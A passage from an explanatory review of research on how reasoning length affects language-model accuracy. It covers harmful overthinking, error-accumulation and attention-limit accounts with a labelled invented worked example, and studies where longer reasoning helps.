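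That last figure includes every lucky early answer as a solution. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't be the main cause, because guessing should work best on multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended ones (24% against 11%). The two kinds of question may also have differed in difficulty. Of the 4,842 harmful attempts the researchers examined, most went wrong through faulty logic or misreading the image, and few through arithmetic. Existing methods for stopping early saved tokens but didn't prevent the harmful cases.

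### How errors accumulate

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model's accuracy might rise and then fall as its reasoning gets longer. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every extra step adds a chance of error. In the simplest version of this explanation, the chance of an error at each step is *T*/(*N* × *M*), where *T* is the difficulty of the problem, *N* the number of steps and *M* the ability of the model.

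If that were the only risk, more steps would always help. To get a peak, each step also needs some risk that doesn't shrink, such as miscopying a number. In an invented example with this second risk at 1% per step,

accuracy = [(1 − *T*/(*N* × *M*)) × 0.99]^*N*

An easy problem has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one 4. The weaker model has an ability of 4 and the stronger one 8.

| Invented case | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 64 steps |
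|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy problem, weaker model | 74% | 75% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 41% |
| Hard problem, weaker model | 0% | 25% | 30% | 32% | 30% | 19% |
| Hard problem, stronger model | 50% | 55% | 56% | 55% | 51% | 32% |

Among these lengths, the weaker model does best with two steps on the easy problem and eight on the hard one, while the stronger model does best with four on the hard one. Accuracy hardly changes near the peak, so a model can use twice the best number of steps and lose very little accuracy. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it sometimes corrects its errors, accuracy falls more slowly at long lengths.

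Other work supports both predictions. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), three small versions of the model Qwen2.5 settled on longer reasoning as problems got harder, from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the harder levels of the MATH set. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that shrinks as ability grows, but it uses different assumptions, under which a more capable model handles more of the problem at each step. In its experiment on AIME problems, the hardest group had no clear best length, although very long reasoning could still lower accuracy.

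### Limits of attention

In Wu and colleagues' formula, an error is as likely at the tenth step as at the hundredth. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps are riskier. A language model draws on what it has already written through a mechanism called attention. They propose that as the text grows, attention spreads over more of it and the model loses track of details it needs. On their account, the chance of an error at step *d* is a starting level plus an amount proportional to *d*.

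They tested this on puzzles that require exact tracking, such as rearranging a list through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the risk of an error were the same at every move, a 78% success rate at 10 moves would imply 47% at 30. If the risk instead starts at 1.9% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per move, close to the rate they estimated, the predicted success rate at 30 moves is 35%. Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model.

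The growing risk fits these results better, but the comparison is between puzzles of different difficulty. It therefore shows that models do worse on problems that require more steps, but not that taking more steps than a problem requires makes them do worse. The evidence that attention is the cause is also incomplete. The spread of attention that Guo and colleagues measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in risk, and they didn't measure the other process they hold responsible. They present their account as a complement to Wu and colleagues', and both could be correct.

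If models simply take too many or too few steps, choosing better lengths should help. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on examples of the best length, its accuracy improved by only 0.9 percentage points. Letting models use a computer program for the tracking helped far more, with accuracy of 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

Extra steps don't necessarily do harm. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a much simplified model that improves a numerical estimate by repeatedly applying the same learned correction. With enough variety in its training, each correction reduces the error, though by less each time. With too little, the corrections overshoot and the error eventually grows. Too little variety in training therefore explains overthinking in this model, without reference to the difficulty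 of the problem.

### Where more reasoning still raises scores

Developers promote longer reasoning as a way to get better answers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that users of OpenAI's reasoning models can choose an effort level from "none" to "max". It also cites Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 scored higher on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science when it was allowed to reason for longer.

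Other recent tests also found that more reasoning can help. In the mechanics study, which used open models such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, switching reasoning on cut several kinds of error to between a third and a fifth of their previous number, though one model used 21 times as many tokens. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models gathered evidence and then made a decision under uncertainty, and extended reasoning was the main difference between strong and weak models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more reasoning could make the strongest models it tested less sensitive to how a choice was presented. For GPT-5, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much.

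Changing a model's effort setting doesn't always change the length of its reasoning. Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. The number of tokens barely changed, and on arithmetic it didn't change at all. Accuracy stayed much the same too, but because the models hardly reasoned for longer, this is little evidence of whether longer reasoning would have helped.

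None of these studies measured accuracy at successive cut-off points in the strongest models of late 2026. The largest models in Guan and colleagues' experiment had about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest model that Hassid and colleagues tested had 670 billion. Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the experiment on a model whose developer releases only summaries of its reasoning, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Davidson's study. If the accumulated-error account is right, stronger models should need fewer steps on any given problem, but people will also give them harder problems, for which the best length is greater.
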